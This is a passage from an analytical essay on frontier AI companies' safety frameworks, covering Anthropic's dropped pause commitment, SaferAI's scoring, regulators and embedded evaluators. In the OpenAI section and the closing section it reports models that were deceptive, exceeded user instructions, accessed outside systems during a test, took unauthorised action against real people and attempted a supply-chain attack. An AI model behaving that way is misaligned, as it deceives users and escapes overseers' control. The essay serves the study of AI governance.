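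Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks because tests and safeguards are changing quickly, and a rule that made sense in 2024 may not make sense now. But a company that can revise its framework can also remove a stopping rule when it becomes inconvenient. Publishing the change lets outsiders object to it but doesn't give them the power to prevent it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

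Anthropic's stopping rule was the strictest in the table. In February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes the current policy as organised around safety roadmaps, regular risk reports, executive approval, external review and a public record of changes.

The main argument for a change like this is that if one company pauses and its rivals don't, dangerous models will probably arrive anyway, and the company that was willing to stop will have less influence over them. Other developers have made related points. Google DeepMind thinks the whole field must adopt its highest level of security, and OpenAI says it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

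This argument is strongest when several companies are about equally advanced. If one is clearly ahead, its pause would delay the danger and give others time to prepare. The argument also applies better to decisions about pausing development than to protecting a particular model. If Anthropic's weights are easy to steal, a competitor's continued training doesn't make the theft less harmful.

Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, and paragraph IV makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. If companies promise to stop only when everyone else does, none has a reason to stop first. Much of the value of Anthropic's earlier rule was that the company had accepted it without waiting for the others. The public may learn more about the company's models from risk reports and outside review, but these are a poor substitute for a rule about what to do when the safeguards aren't ready,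 because a company can publish a frank account of a risk and still accept it.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused work twice in the following months. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test, and OpenAI was tightening its controls and rewriting its safety rules. The pause at least resembles the stopping rule in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which requires a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

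The second decision was not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed this on 28 September. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. That makes the faults more serious, because a model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

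The "bar" appears to have been an internal standard for alignment, not one of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's published framework. Version 2 of the framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It mentions deception under "undermining safeguards", a research category with no threshold, so poor results on an alignment test would not by themselves trigger its stopping rule. This is an inference from the older text, and OpenAI was already rewriting its rules by then.

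OpenAI (2026) introduced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. None of the public accounts of the Astra decision cites a threshold from either document.

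The decision shows that a company will sometimes hold back a finished product over safety, even when its published thresholds don't clearly require it. But it was easier than a general pause would have been. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new flagship model to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. That objection is stronger because OpenAI used an unpublished standard. The company could presumably have set the bar a little lower and released the model, and outsiders would have had no written rule to hold it to.

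## How outside reviewers judged the frameworks

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks, all from signatories. The eight of the twenty signatories without one were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. The count is now a year old, so some of them may have published since.

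Ten of the twelve North American signatories had published a framework, compared with only two of the eight from elsewhere, Naver and G42. None of the three Chinese signatories had.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework. It leaves out IBM and Samsung, which were among the original sixteen signatories but are not among the twelve publishers METR lists, so the right number seems to be eight. Some important developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. Seventeen Chinese companies had reportedly signed commitments to develop frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues could not find any public ones.

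### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They drew the criteria from established risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four dimensions. Risk identification covers finding dangers and working out how they could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

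Each criterion is scored from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the matter, to 100%, if there is nothing left to improve. A framework gets 50% for decent information with important gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may"). The researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by importance, and the overall score is the average of the four dimension scores. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency. The team also published over 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, so a company can see the reasons for a score it disagrees with.

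| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
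| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copies the best existing practice on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

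These figures come from a revised version of the study. They differ little from the original scores, which were 35% for Anthropic and 52% for the imaginary company. Anthropic's revised score is still based on version 2.2 of its policy, so it doesn't reflect that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

SaferAI changed its method much more between its 2024 ratings and this study. In 2024 it gave credit for anything a company had published, including research papers. It now considers only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and partly because a paper may describe something the company did only once.

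### What the frameworks leave out

Nine companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The companies track the dangers on their lists but have no process for finding others. OpenAI did better in an early version of its framework, where it set up a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

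Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, SaferAI's term for the most risk a company is willing to accept. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless it also gravely injured many more people or did enormous economic damage. Neither company specifies how likely such an event would have to be for the company to stop.

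Safeguards against losing control of a model were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. The companies mostly describe research they hope will produce such safeguards. Google DeepMind, for example, is "actively researching approaches" for models that reach its highest level of concern about misalignment. This may be honest, since nobody has a reliable solution. But a company could still commit to what it will do if its models reach that level before the research succeeds.

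Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately of certain threats, but under the August version it "may" do so. The final version also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber tests. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of those results, but the company published no explanation that would let outsiders rule that out. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to know who is responsible.

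### How much the low scores mean

Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores are to be expected in a young field. Nuclear and aviation companies took decades to develop the practices behind the criteria, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic does only a third of what a responsible company could do today.

The field's youth explains some gaps better than others, though. In risk analysis, combining the best marks from all twelve companies gives only 39%, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. In governance, the same combination gives 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and appointing an auditor requires no new science. Yet seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic had a senior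 executive clearly dedicated to overseeing these risks.

Grading documents also has limits, because a company may take precautions it hasn't published or publish promises it doesn't keep. xAI had committed to sharing test results for its models, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually describes a model and reports those results. A framework can also earn a good mark for having thresholds even if the company has set them too high to catch anything, because reviewers check whether a process exists, not whether it works.

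Rankings depend on what the reviewer counts. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42's third place calls for particular caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the study discloses. G42 may also find it easier to make ambitious promises if its models are less capable and it faces less pressure to act on those promises. The study is therefore much better evidence of which promises the frameworks lack than of which company is safest.

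### What older industries would add

Ziosi and colleagues reached similar conclusions in October 2025 by comparing the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The standards included ISO 31000 (a general guide to managing risk), its counterpart for AI, and one for medical devices. Their memo doesn't grade the companies, so it avoids some of the arguments about scoring.

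The main problem the reviewers found was that companies often don't spell out the reasoning behind their thresholds. Under the standards, an organisation should define what it means by risk, justify the criteria it uses to judge risks, and connect its test results to how severe and how likely a harm is. A company might state in its framework that a model has reached a "high" level without explaining how much danger that represents or whether "high" means the same thing for cyberattacks as for biological weapons. The memo recommends making levels comparable across types of risk and deciding beforehand which options a test result can trigger, such as proceeding, strengthening safeguards or withholding the model.

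The standards also have weaknesses. Experts wrote the AI standards before general-purpose models became so important, and ISO reviews its standards only about every five years. Some frameworks have useful features that are rare in general standards, including channels for reporting serious incidents and tests in which outsiders try to defeat the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues therefore want future standards to combine elements of existing standards and the frameworks, which seems more useful than asking AI companies to adopt an old standard unchanged.

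The agreement between these reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Ben Bucknall co-wrote the UK institute's report and the Oxford memo, and Siméon Campos co-wrote the memo and SaferAI's study. SaferAI also based its criteria on earlier work led by Campos.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer made a more fundamental criticism for MIRI in April 2025, though they were not speaking for the institute as a whole. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a company needs to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those it can't yet detect. They think most frameworks attempt the first task, some begin the second, and almost none deal with the third.

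The reviewers' best example is Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive AI. The company recognised the risk but left it out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. It also promised to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat posing a substantial risk. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if Anthropic didn't understand the danger, it had little basis for treating it as small. Google DeepMind included manipulation in its framework, which shows that a company can at least begin to track such a risk.

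The three authors also want companies to give numerical estimates for risks they haven't thought of, and a company to stop if its total risk exceeds the expected benefits. They accept that any figure for unknown dangers would be a guess, but argue that publishing it shows how much danger a company believes it is creating and lets others challenge the estimate. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

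NASA has a better basis for its numbers than an AI company would have for dangers it hasn't imagined. If two companies estimated the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe at 0.1% and 5%, outsiders would have almost no way to tell which was closer. Still, a company that published 5% and continued anyway would have to defend that choice, which it can now avoid doing.

The authors also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with today's understanding. Readers can reject that belief and still accept their point about missing risks. Parts of the critique are dated because it covers OpenAI's 2023 framework and xAI's draft, both since replaced. Later events supported the authors' concern about Anthropic, which had removed its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Less than a year later, Anthropic dropped the commitment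 to pause as well.

### What outsiders can now check

Some of the promises now have legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use internally, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. But as Stelling and colleagues note, it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vague promises, because it is easier to prove that a company missed a test it promised to run every three months than that it failed to test "as appropriate."

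Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company sends its framework to the EU AI Office, and the framework has to meet set criteria. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives a regulator firmer standards to check against than SB 53 does, because the company can't choose all of them itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published separate documents about their legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's older policy because it was more comprehensive than the *Frontier Compliance Framework* the company published in December 2025. If regulators enforce only the compliance framework, some of Anthropic's most important promises could remain voluntary.

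The White House chose self-regulation, and on 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes its focus as independent audits and strong internal controls. Mascellino (2026) adds in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions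 about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Independent audits would fill one of the largest gaps that SaferAI's study found. How much they help depends on what the auditors examine and whether they can publish their findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting outsiders work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

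These assessors can compare what a company does with what it has promised, which nobody can do from a framework alone. Their right to publish is also new. In SaferAI's study, all twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these assessors depend on an agreement that the company could presumably end. The public also has to trust that redactions don't remove the most important findings.

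Outsiders in the UK have less to rely on because the country has no law governing frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps, including no definition of acceptable risks, no independent verification and no powers to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on voluntary cooperation, and companies don't have to give it access to a model before release.

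The committee also disagrees with a premise of the Seoul commitments. It thinks that government, which is accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas SaferAI and MIRI want companies to state how much they will accept. The committee's position is stronger in principle, because the people exposed to a catastrophe never agreed to the company's limit. But until a government sets a limit, a clear one from the company is better than none.

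### Risks before release

Much of the early work on frameworks focused on what companies should do before releasing a model. That now looks too late for some risks. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later examined why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through the software supply chain, meaning the shared code that other programs depend on. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Testing a model can therefore be dangerous in itself, and safeguards applied only at release would not cover that danger.

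AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is partly a response to this change. AISI says rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their models, especially now that risks are emerging during development. It drew on three years of testing models to judge which new practices are most urgent. The work also follows the prime minister's commitment in September to develop principles and standards for building the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

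AISI wants to develop these practices with companies and other governments, and isn't trying to make them compulsory. It says the results could later inform formal technical standards.
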